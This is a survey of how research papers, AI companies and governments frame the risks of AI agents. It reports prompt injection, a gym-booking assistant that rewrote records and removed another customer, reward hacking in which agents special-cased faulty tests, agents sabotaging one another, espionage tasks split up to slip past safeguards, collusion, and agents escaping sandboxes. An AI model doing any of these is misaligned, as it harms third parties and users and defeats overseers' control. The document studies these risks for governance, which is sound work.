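# How academic, developer and government frameworks describe the risks of AI agents

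## What the frameworks are and how they can be compared

An AI agent, or agentic AI system, plans and acts towards a goal over several steps with limited human supervision. Businesses use agents to write code, serve customers and automate office work. Since 2023, academics, AI companies and governments have all published frameworks for the risks of these systems. Here, a framework means any published document, binding or not, that sets out which risks agents pose, who should act on them and how. The frameworks range from a book-length treatise on ethics to security manuals and a European statute, and they define "agent" differently.

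### How an agent differs from a chatbot

An AI agent can carry out a task that a chatbot can only answer questions about. Suppose an employee returns from a business trip with photographed receipts. A chatbot can read the amount and the hotel's name from a photo, but she must type both into her company's expense system herself, whereas an agent files the claim for her. The receipts example comes from *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The post describes an agent's work as a loop: it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished the task or needs a person.

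The agent plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorize the expense and submit it. It then acts, processing the receipts one at a time. When the expense system flags the hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent observes that the submission has failed and that it doesn't know what the cap is. It adjusts by asking to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Once the employee agrees, it revises the plan and continues.

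The agent saves the employee time because nobody had to write these steps out in advance, but for the same reason she cannot be sure what it will do. A less careful agent might get the hotel bill paid by splitting it into two smaller claims, which would break the rule.

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model is the trained AI system that reads, reasons and writes. The harness is the instructions, limits and software around the model that turn it into an agent. In the expenses case, it might include a rule that the user must confirm each claim before the agent submits it. Tools are the services the agent can use, such as email or the expense system. Without them, the model could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs and the files and systems it can reach there. The same agent can access different data and do different damage on a company laptop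 than on a private phone.

### The parties

Most frameworks assign duties to particular parties, and their names for these parties vary less than their definitions of an agent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes three parties. The model developer trains the AI model that powers the agent. The deployer builds or runs an agent on a model and offers it to users or staff. The user is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task.

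A company can hold more than one of these roles or share a role with another company. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an assistant that schedules meetings. OpenAI trained the underlying model, GPT-4, so it is the model developer. OpenAI also runs the infrastructure that connects the model to its tools, while another firm writes the app's interface, standing instructions and email template, so both are deployers. The customer who enters the scheduling requirements is the user.

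A third party is anyone affected by an agent's actions who neither runs nor uses the agent. Shavit and colleagues apply the term mainly to people and services that deal with the agent, but an agent can also harm people who have no dealings with it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's agency for signals intelligence and cyber security, commented on a news report about a user who had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system so that it could reserve places earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer, who had never dealt with it, from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it.

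### Basic terms

Two terms come from computer security. Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its present task needs. A calendar bot breaks this rule if it can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, an example given in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads, to make the agent act for the attacker. For example, an agent searching an inbox might open a message containing instructions to forward the last ten emails to a stranger, and a vulnerable model might comply. Least privilege limits what the attacker gains, since an agent without permission to send email cannot forward any, but it does not prevent the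 attack itself.

Other terms concern human supervision. An approval point is a step at which the agent must stop until a person agrees to the next action. For instance, a user of Claude can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends anyone an invitation. Approval fatigue is the habit of agreeing to an agent's requests without reading them, because there are so many. Anthropic acknowledges that users of its own products sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust an automated system too much because it has usually worked. An employee whose agent has filed forty correct claims may approve the next one without checking it, even if it is the only request she sees that week. Fewer requests would fix approval fatigue but might not reduce automation bias.

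An agent can also cause harm when there is no attacker and its supervisor is paying attention. It may pursue a misaligned goal, which is one its developer or user did not intend. The six security agencies describe an agent told to maximize a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts. The agencies call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets the letter of its objective through a shortcut that defeats the purpose.

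Multi-agent risk is harm that arises from the interaction of several agents, not from any one alone. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives two examples from industry. In a supply chain, one agent invents an inventory figure, and the agents after it order far too much or too little stock. In a factory, agents that manage machines and agents that manage inventory work towards the same production target, but their separate calculations combine to leave one machine short of resources and create a bottleneck. The factory case fits the definition better because the supply chain failure starts with one agent's error, while testing each factory agent separately might reveal no fault.

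### Kinds of document

The frameworks fall into four broad kinds. Research papers try to identify harms and explain their causes, often before the harms are common. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* explicitly to anticipate the effects of systems that were not yet in wide public use. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) covers topics including safety, privacy, the environment and friendship with machines. Other researchers survey existing systems. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) found that only 19.4% of the agentic systems it covered disclosed a formal safety policy, and that fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation.

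Companies publish white papers and principles. OpenAI's white paper proposes practices that the whole industry might adopt, while Anthropic's five principles, first published in August 2025, guide its own products. Both companies sell the technology, and neither document has legal force by itself.

State bodies issue voluntary guidance. Singapore's framework addresses organisations that deploy agents, and the six security agencies write for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The French, British and Spanish data protection authorities have also published on agents, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that set out safety and security measures and also name 19 settings where these bodies want agents used, according to *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI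 agents* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, 2025), but it was not written specifically for agents. The Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover agents.

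However, academics, companies and governments contribute to one another's documents. Most of the people who wrote *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* worked at Google, and others were at universities such as Oxford, Delft and Edinburgh. Anthropic has sent advice on the security of agents to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). IMDA wrote its framework with the help of leading companies, and the second version incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies, according to *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) by the regulatory news service MLex. Contributors to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, officials from Singapore, India, South Korea and the EU, and Alan Chan and Tegan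 Maharaj, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on agentic harms. Two documents from different groups may therefore agree partly because the same people contributed to both.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Chan and colleagues: academic paper on four properties that make a system more agentic |
| December 2023 | Shavit and colleagues: OpenAI's white paper on practices for developers, deployers and users |
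| April 2024 | Gabriel and colleagues: Google DeepMind's study of the ethics of AI assistants |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | *The AI Agent Index*: survey of agents and of their safety disclosures |
| August 2025 | Anthropic's five principles for trustworthy agents |
| January 2026 | IMDA: Singapore's framework for agentic AI, version 1.0 |
| May 2026 | Australian Signals Directorate and five partners: joint security guidance |
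| May 2026 | China's guidelines on AI agents |
| May 2026 | Singapore's framework, version 1.5 |
| July 2026 | Singapore AI Safety Institute: research priorities, with a companion report on managing the risks of agents |
| During 2026 | NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative; the French data protection authority's note on agents |
| December 2026 | Agreed start of the AI Act's watermarking duty for AI-generated content |

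Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that Singapore had the only formal framework devoted to agents. That was no longer true by the end of May 2026.

### Six questions

These documents are hard to compare because their purposes differ so much. Six questions make the comparison easier, and the gym booking shows why the answers matter.

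1. What counts as an agent? IMDA concedes that there is "no consensus". The European Commission reports broad agreement on a minimum, namely that an agent takes in input from its environment and carries out actions that may affect it. Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, and long-term planning is one of the properties that raise it. A customer-service bot that looks up an order meets the Commission's minimum but would rank low on the scale of Chan and colleagues. The gym assistant is an agent on either view.

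2. Which feature produces the harm? One could blame the assistant's pursuit of a booking by means its user did not intend, the weakness in the gym's system that let it change the records, or the lack of an approval point before the removal. Each diagnosis is plausible and each points to a different repair, so a framework's account of causes largely settles what it will recommend.

3. Who is harmed? The user got what he or she asked for, and another customer paid for it. A framework concerned only with whether agents serve their users faithfully could miss this case. Chan and colleagues look beyond individuals altogether, to effects on marginalised groups and to the concentration of power.

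4. Who must act? In its comment on the gym case the Australian Signals Directorate advised people who use agents, organisations that provide online services and organisations that develop software. Shavit and colleagues would also ask what the model developer could have done.

5. What remedy does the framework propose? Many remedies restrict the agent, through narrower access or more approval points. Others change how developers train the model or how deployers test it. The six security agencies go further and recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all before handing it to an agent.

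6. What force does it have? A company can rewrite its own principles. Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. The AI Act binds, but not all at once. Under changes that SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* describes, its rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education apply only from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028.

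## Academic papers on harms from the properties of agents

Research papers gave some of the first detailed accounts of which features of an agent produce harm. The earliest of the main papers was written in 2023 by Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers mostly at Canadian and British universities. They wrote for a community that studies algorithmic harm in fields such as hiring, policing and health care, and they wanted to correct the view that developers fully control what their algorithms do. That view fits a payroll program but fits machine learning badly, because developers give a system a task and a way of learning without writing down the steps it will take.

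### Four properties

Chan and colleagues arrange the harms they expect by type, not by property, but their examples show how each of their four properties contributes.

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it. A student who compiles a literature review with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and takes the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic, but the student no longer decides which papers matter. A system that chooses its own method may find a better one than any person would. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a match that included a move that baffled human observers. A system may also find a method that the person would have forbidden, as the gym assistant did.

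Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system behaves as if its makers had built it to achieve one measurable objective. Such an objective seldom captures everything its makers want. A system that learned to maximize its score in the video game CoastRunners left the track and circled forever, earning a high score without finishing the race. Exploiting a flaw in the measure of success in this way is called reward hacking. It can become abruptly more common with larger models and longer training, since a more capable system is better at finding such flaws. Chan and colleagues expect reward hacking to have far worse results in finance, health care or law. They add that developers may deploy a system they know is prone to it if the harm will fall on other people.

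Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a person in between. When a system acts directly, nobody is there to catch its errors, though it is not necessarily more likely to make them. Of the four properties, this is the closest to what most people call autonomy, but it is not enough for agency. Chan and colleagues call many factory robots autonomous because they run for long periods without an operator, but deny that they have agency because they affect only the product in front of them.

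Long-term planning is the degree to which a system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or makes predictions far ahead. A social media recommender system that aims only at the next click does best by guessing what the user already likes, while one that aims at long-term engagement can also gain by changing what the user likes. Chan and colleagues cite several studies showing that long-horizon recommenders have this incentive, and companies such as YouTube had already deployed such systems. It is harder to establish whether those systems do manipulate their users, and the paper calls measuring this an open problem.

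The paper treats agency as a matter of degree because the disciplines that use the word disagree about what it means. Many philosophers associate it with intentions, sociologists contrast it with social structure, and a leading AI textbook uses the test of whether a system selects the actions that should maximize its performance measure. Treating agency as a matter of degree lets researchers study harms without settling that dispute, and OpenAI's white paper took a similar approach ten months later. Chan and colleagues also propose that society might set a threshold of agency above which nobody could use a system in sectors such as energy, the military or criminal justice. Applying a threshold would require a way to measure agency, which they leave to later work. For example, they give no rule for comparing a system that plans far ahead but acts only through people with one that acts directly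 but plans little.

### From properties to social harms

Systemic harms pervade society, and delayed harms appear some time after their cause. The two often occur together, and low-stakes decisions can produce both. For example, Chan and colleagues point to evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States, a harm that no tenant could have identified from one rent quote.

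Collective disempowerment is a loss of people's ability to decide together how to govern their communities. It can happen in two ways. In the first, everybody loses power. A government might hand tax policy to an AI system in a single decision, or many organisations might each delegate a little more to save money, with none facing a risk large enough to make it stop. Citizens would then struggle to learn why the system had decided as it did, since explaining one decision does not explain a plan that runs over years. In the second, power concentrates among the software developers, executives, investors and professors whom the sociologists Burrell and Fourcade call the "coding elite". Large companies produce most of the large-scale results in machine learning, and more capable agents would let them extend their products into work such as running a business. Breaking up a dominant company would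 help in the second case but do little in the first.

The paper also describes harms that researchers had barely begun to observe in 2023. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues to achieve another goal. Some, such as acquiring money, help with almost any goal, so a system might seek power over people even if nobody gave it a malicious instruction. There was evidence at the time that a certain kind of training made a language model more likely to express a wish for wealth or to persuade its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues caution against reading too much into this evidence, because expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

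### Agency and responsibility

Chan and colleagues argue that agency and responsibility are separate, so a company can answer for its AI system just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They are responding to the objection that calling software an agent may lead people to blame the software and forget the company behind it. They also call for attention to the economic incentives and company cultures that push developers to release systems early. They add that people who think software cannot have agency will fail to notice when they are handing over their own agency to it.

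*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) predicts that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that talk of human-like agency in legislation could also move responsibility away from the organisations that design and deploy AI systems.

Experiments on ordinary people's judgments give Chan and colleagues some support. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged chains of events that involved a user, an AI system and, in one study, its developer. The AI's degree of agency affected how participants judged the user and the AI, but not how they judged the developer. They still held developers causally responsible when they saw the AI as a leading cause. Including the developer reduced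 the blame participants placed on the user. Courts and corporate lawyers may reason differently.

The comparison with an employer is weakest when there are many possible employers. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) counts the designers of a system's many components, its deployers and its users among the responsible parties. The list grows when several agents are involved. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers and is hard to assign clearly. Even if some human is responsible, a person who has been harmed may not know whom to sue.

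### Four scales

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adds some of the gradations that the 2023 paper lacked. Kasirzadeh works at Carnegie Mellon University and Gabriel at Google DeepMind, where he also led the study of AI assistants. They compared seven computer science definitions of an agent and identified four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5.

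| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Automates a single task and leaves the rest under direct oversight | Does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions | Does every task without oversight |
| Efficacy | Has a minor effect inside a simulation | Has a minor effect on the physical world, or a substantial one through people | Comes close to full control of a physical environment |
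| Goal complexity | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones |
| Generality | Masters one task, such as a single game | Works in several domains that need different abilities | Does all human cognitive tasks |

The autonomy scale adapts one that engineers use for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. An agent with a minor effect scores 1 in a simulation, 2 where people must carry out its suggestions and 3 in the physical world. In each environment, an intermediate effect scores one point more than a minor effect, and a comprehensive effect scores two points more. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in all three.

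ChatGPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 chatbot, scores 2 for autonomy because it composes answers alone but depends on a person to start each task and check the result. It also scores 2 for efficacy because it influences the world only through its readers. It scores 3 for goal complexity because it handles complicated requests but lacks the reasoning to break down the hardest ones, and 3 for generality because it can translate, advise and retrieve information. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy because it drives itself, though it may ask remote staff for help in unusual situations. It also scores 4 for efficacy because its movements in traffic can have irreversible effects, and 4 for goal complexity because it must balance safety, speed, traffic rules and passenger comfort. It scores only 2 for generality because it can only drive.

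With these profiles, the car and the chatbot need different kinds of supervision, a difference that a single ranking from "less agentic" to "more agentic" would hide. The car's autonomy and efficacy justify continuous monitoring, a way to override it and thorough safety testing, but a transport regulator can handle all of that. The chatbot can do less harm directly, but people use it in so many fields that no single-sector regulator covers them all.

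Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with access to tools such as a web browser, at 3 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Tools, memory or a new set of users can raise an agent's scores even if its underlying model stays the same. A deployer can therefore create a riskier agent without training anything, and the model developer's assessment may soon be out of date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing each deployment regularly but do not specify when one agent becomes a different agent.

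The efficacy scale works least well for the software agents that most organisations now use. Its three environments are simulated, physical, and "mediated", where people must carry out what the system proposes. The gym assistant changed real records itself, without touching any physical object, so it fits none of the three. The scoring also leaves room for judgment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 1 because it can affect only the outcome of a game, although its complete mastery of the simulated board might count as a comprehensive effect, which would score 3. They call the scores heuristics and say that finding and validating proper metrics is still a large task.

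*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) presents a rival scale that treats autonomy as something people choose. It defines five levels by the role left to the user, and shows how a developer could build one agent at different levels with the same model, tools and environment. On this view, a capable agent need not be autonomous, and it makes sense to ask a company why it chose its agent's level.

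### Harms that arise between agents

The scales describe one agent at a time, while *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) examines what can go wrong when agents interact. The report, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, has 44 authors, including Chan, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, so the three papers are not independent of one another. It excludes risks that could arise in essentially the same way with one agent and sorts the rest into three failure modes, according to whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

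Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. The researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, although each correctly followed its own rules. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Because the researchers built in the incompatibility, the experiment shows that such failures are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are. The researchers expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating, except when there is no time to communicate.

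"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" defines conflict as any failure to cooperate among agents whose goals partly differ, including the exhaustion of a shared resource. In GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues, groups of agents fished a lake, grazed animals on a common pasture or managed industrial pollution. Even with the most advanced of 15 language models, the agents avoided collapse in only 54% of cases. Aligning each agent more closely with its owner would not necessarily help, because if the owners' interests conflict, loyal agents will pursue those conflicting interests.

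Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually at the expense of a third party. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. A study found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with some competition. Of the three cases, this one has the best real-world evidence, although the study inferred collusion from prices and the algorithms were much simpler than today's agents. Competition law may be difficult to apply to such cases, because it is hard to say that a pricing algorithm intended to collude.

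Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, which can lead to more than one of these failures:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another does not, which can cause bargaining to fail or reward deception.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training and competition favour agents with undesirable traits, such as aggression.
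- Destabilising dynamics: agents react to one another's reactions, as trading programs did in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss deals that would benefit both sides, while firm commitments can also serve as threats.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents make new attacks possible and offer attackers new targets.

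### An experiment on cheating that spreads

Developers mostly test agents alone, which will miss some risks if Hammond and colleagues are right. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) bears directly on this claim. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as an agent. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to special-case the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test anyway.

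Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

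To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set up to cheat, and no work was labelled. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12%. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment where this had happened, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

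These results support the claim that tests of single agents can mislead, but they do not show that working with other agents in itself makes an agent cheat. A third of team members cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it appeared as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. Much of the effect thus seems to come from having a method that works and a sign that the system allows it. Teams matter because a shared record passes both from one agent to the next.

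The habit also had limits. On a second problem in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among the rest, but the gap almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

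Cheating arose without anyone planting it in a swarm of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. As in Vaid's experiments, an automatic check approved bad work and a shared store passed it on.

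### What critics say is missing

Academic lists of agent risks offer little that a company deploying an agent can act on. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) describes a gap between abstract lists of risks and concrete controls, and tries to close it with a procedure that begins with an inventory of what an agent can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university, traces risks to an agent's components, design and capabilities, and pairs each risk with technical controls. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), produced in Australia with government support, addresses how to analyse risk in groups of agents. Such work builds on the academic lists, which suggests that the lists are more incomplete than wrong.

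The lack of evidence about how often harms occur is more serious, because deployers cannot use this research to estimate whether a given failure will happen once in a hundred tasks or once in a million. Raji and Bashir examined 21 peer-reviewed papers, including the one by Chan and colleagues, and labelled only one as empirical. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) finds that existing accounts of agent risks mainly reflect the views of experts and governance bodies, and looks instead at how developers handle risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) identifies three studies that assess agency and finds only a weak positive signal in narrow domains. An agent's success on long programming tasks does not show that it could do dangerous work of a different kind.

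The papers already address these complaints in part. Data on how often harms occur could not have existed for the systems that Chan and colleagues had in mind in 2023. They recommend small studies and simulations before deployment, but warn that finding no harm in them does not prove a system safe. Hammond and colleagues call for methods to estimate how likely and how severe multi-agent failures are, and for checks on whether simulations match real deployments. Both answers were fair at the time, but they become less satisfying as agents spread and real-world data can be collected.

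Chan and colleagues also considered the objection that their concern was premature, because agents in 2023 planned badly and their failures might put buyers off. They replied that larger models and more data would make systems noticeably more agentic without any breakthrough, and that hype and investment would outweigh the failures. Another objection was that such forecasts make the technology seem inevitable and so weaken the case for stopping it. They answered that the same person can campaign to ban a use of AI and study how to make it less harmful in case the campaign fails.

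### Predictions of 2023 and later events

The forecast of wider use has come true. KPMG figures quoted by Raji and Bashir show that the share of organisations deploying agents rose from about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. Reward hacking by deployed systems now also occurs outside video games, though the clearest cases come from programming and mathematics rather than finance, health care and law, the fields Chan and colleagues had in mind.

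The evidence on instrumental goals is also stronger now than in 2023, when it consisted of a model's statements rather than its actions. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents with conflicting goals worked on the same code. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage. But Anthropic had set up the conflict, so the experiment does not show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

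Anderson, who works for the foundation that published the report by Hammond and colleagues, also argues that real incidents have borne out the report's warnings. In one case, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents, which got the work past safeguards that examined each piece alone. This closely matches the warning about abilities that no single agent has. In another case, OpenAI agents under test coordinated through an unintended channel while attacking the AI company Hugging Face, and some cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. The group's role is less certain here. Anderson concedes that the agents that found the channel were probably already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had switched off monitoring for the test and used models with weakened refusals.

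Chan and colleagues saw no clear possibility of regulation in the near future, but this forecast failed when the EU AI Act entered into force 18 months later. Systemic harm and collective disempowerment remain the hardest predictions to check. They build up from decisions that each look harmless, so neither an incident report nor a five-round experiment is likely to reveal them.

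## OpenAI's practices for governing agentic systems

In December 2023 Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI set out what developers, deployers and users could each do to keep AI agents safe. Few agents worked well at the time, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Chan and colleagues had already described what might go wrong, and Shavit and colleagues asked who could prevent it. They proposed seven practices as building blocks for a standard that the industry had yet to agree on, and listed open questions after each one. They also announced grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on the effects of agents and on ways to make them safe. By November 2026 OpenAI had turned some of the open questions into rules for its own staff, largely because its agents had escaped from environments meant to contain them.

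### Agenticness and its components

Shavit and colleagues use the word "agenticness" for the degree to which a system can adapt to achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. It has four components. Goal complexity is how hard the system's goals would be for a person and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. A system that answers questions about law and programming has greater goal complexity than one that only sorts the same questions by subject. Environmental complexity is how complex the settings are in which the system can succeed, and is greater for a program that plays every board game expertly than for one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system reacts to the unexpected, which human customer-service staff do better than rule-based software. Independent execution is how reliably the system achieves its goals with little human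 help. Some cars, for example, can drive themselves under certain road conditions.

The definition does not require consciousness, a human-like manner or a body, and the researchers assume that people set the goals. They distinguish agenticness from performance on a given task, but they include reliability in their definition of independent execution. An unsupervised agent that often fails therefore counts as less agentic than one that usually succeeds, even though the less reliable agent may do more damage.

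The paper sorts problems into failures, vulnerabilities and abuses. In a failure, the agent misses its objective or meets it in a harmful way. A vulnerability allows an attacker to take over or undermine the agent, as in prompt injection. In an abuse, someone uses an agent for a harmful purpose, such as running a scam. The model developer, the deployer and the user share responsibility for preventing these problems, in proportions that depend on the setting. If a hospital uses an agent for diagnosis, more responsibility may fall on the doctor, who is the user. If a company sells the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic app, more may fall on the company.

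### The plane ticket to Japan

Shavit and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show why it can be hard to assign blame when an agent causes harm. A user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable. The deployer could have blocked purchases the user hadn't explicitly approved. The user could have refused to let an unreliable system spend money, and the airline could have required a person's consent to each sale. Since any of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. In the worst case, the blame falls on a party that could not reasonably have done anything to prevent it.

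Shavit and colleagues draw on the economics of accident law, which treats liability as a way to make harm rarer and less severe at the lowest cost. A party that will never be held liable for a harm has little reason to spend money on preventing it. They conclude that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. This entity can be a person, a company or another legal body, but not an AI system alone. To decide who is accountable, society would agree on baseline practices for each party and, after an accident, determine who had departed from them. Courts, regulators and the parties to insurance contracts could all use such a baseline. They mention more radical proposals, such as legal personhood for agents combined with compulsory insurance, but recommend no particular scheme.

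This argument does not fully settle who is responsible if everyone follows the baseline and the agent still buys the ticket. Somebody must answer for the loss even though everyone followed good practice. Lawmakers could close the gap by making one party, perhaps the deployer, liable regardless of fault, but Shavit and colleagues do not say which party it should be. The principle also covers only direct harms, so it does not help people who lose out from the combined effect of many agents.

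### Testing, limits and defaults

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" recommends that the deployer or the user first test whether an agent suits the task. While building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud service, one early deployer split the work into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and tested each part separately. An agent can pass every test of this kind and still fail at the whole task, because small error rates compound.

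Shavit and colleagues make this point without figures, but a simple calculation illustrates it. If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, and the task requires all *n* steps, its chance of completing the task is *p*ⁿ. At 99% success per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605) and a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366). To complete 99% of its 100-step tasks, the agent could fail at only about one step in 10,000.

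The formula assumes that success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next, and that a single error makes the whole task fail. Real agents can violate both assumptions. An agent that notices a failed step and tries another way, as the expenses agent did, will complete more tasks than the formula implies. So will an agent whose errors cluster. If it completed 99 of 100 equally long tasks perfectly and failed at every step of the last, its success rate would be 99% for both steps and tasks. But an agent that loses track of its instructions as a task grows longer will do worse than one would expect from its record on short tasks. Calculation is therefore a poor substitute for testing, and Shavit and colleagues see few better options than testing the complete agent in conditions close to real use. Even these tests miss rare events, which have slowed the deployment of self-driving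 cars.

Limits and approval points can catch some of the problems that testing misses. The deployer can require the user's approval for a large, irreversible payment, ban actions such as controlling weapons, or pause the agent after a set time until a person reauthorizes it. Developers can also build limits into the model, and users can set their own. Approval helps only if users understand what they are approving, and approval fatigue makes that less likely.

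A capable agent might also get round a ban on a particular action. If it is allowed to send email, it could persuade a person to take the action for it. Shavit and colleagues suggested tightly controlling the agent's network access and running it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. They doubted that the sandboxes of 2023 would contain highly capable agents, and asked how a company could test a sandbox without risking a real escape.

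The model developer is mainly responsible for default behaviours. Users rarely state all their preferences, so the developer should train the model to fill the gaps with common-sense assumptions, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money". That default might have prevented the flight to Japan. An agent should also choose the least disruptive way to reach its goal, and ask when the user's wishes are unclear. But frequent questions make an agent tiresome to use, and the answers may contain sensitive information. More information about the user does not guarantee better behaviour either, since some models use it to tell people what they want to hear.

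### Watching, tracing and stopping an agent

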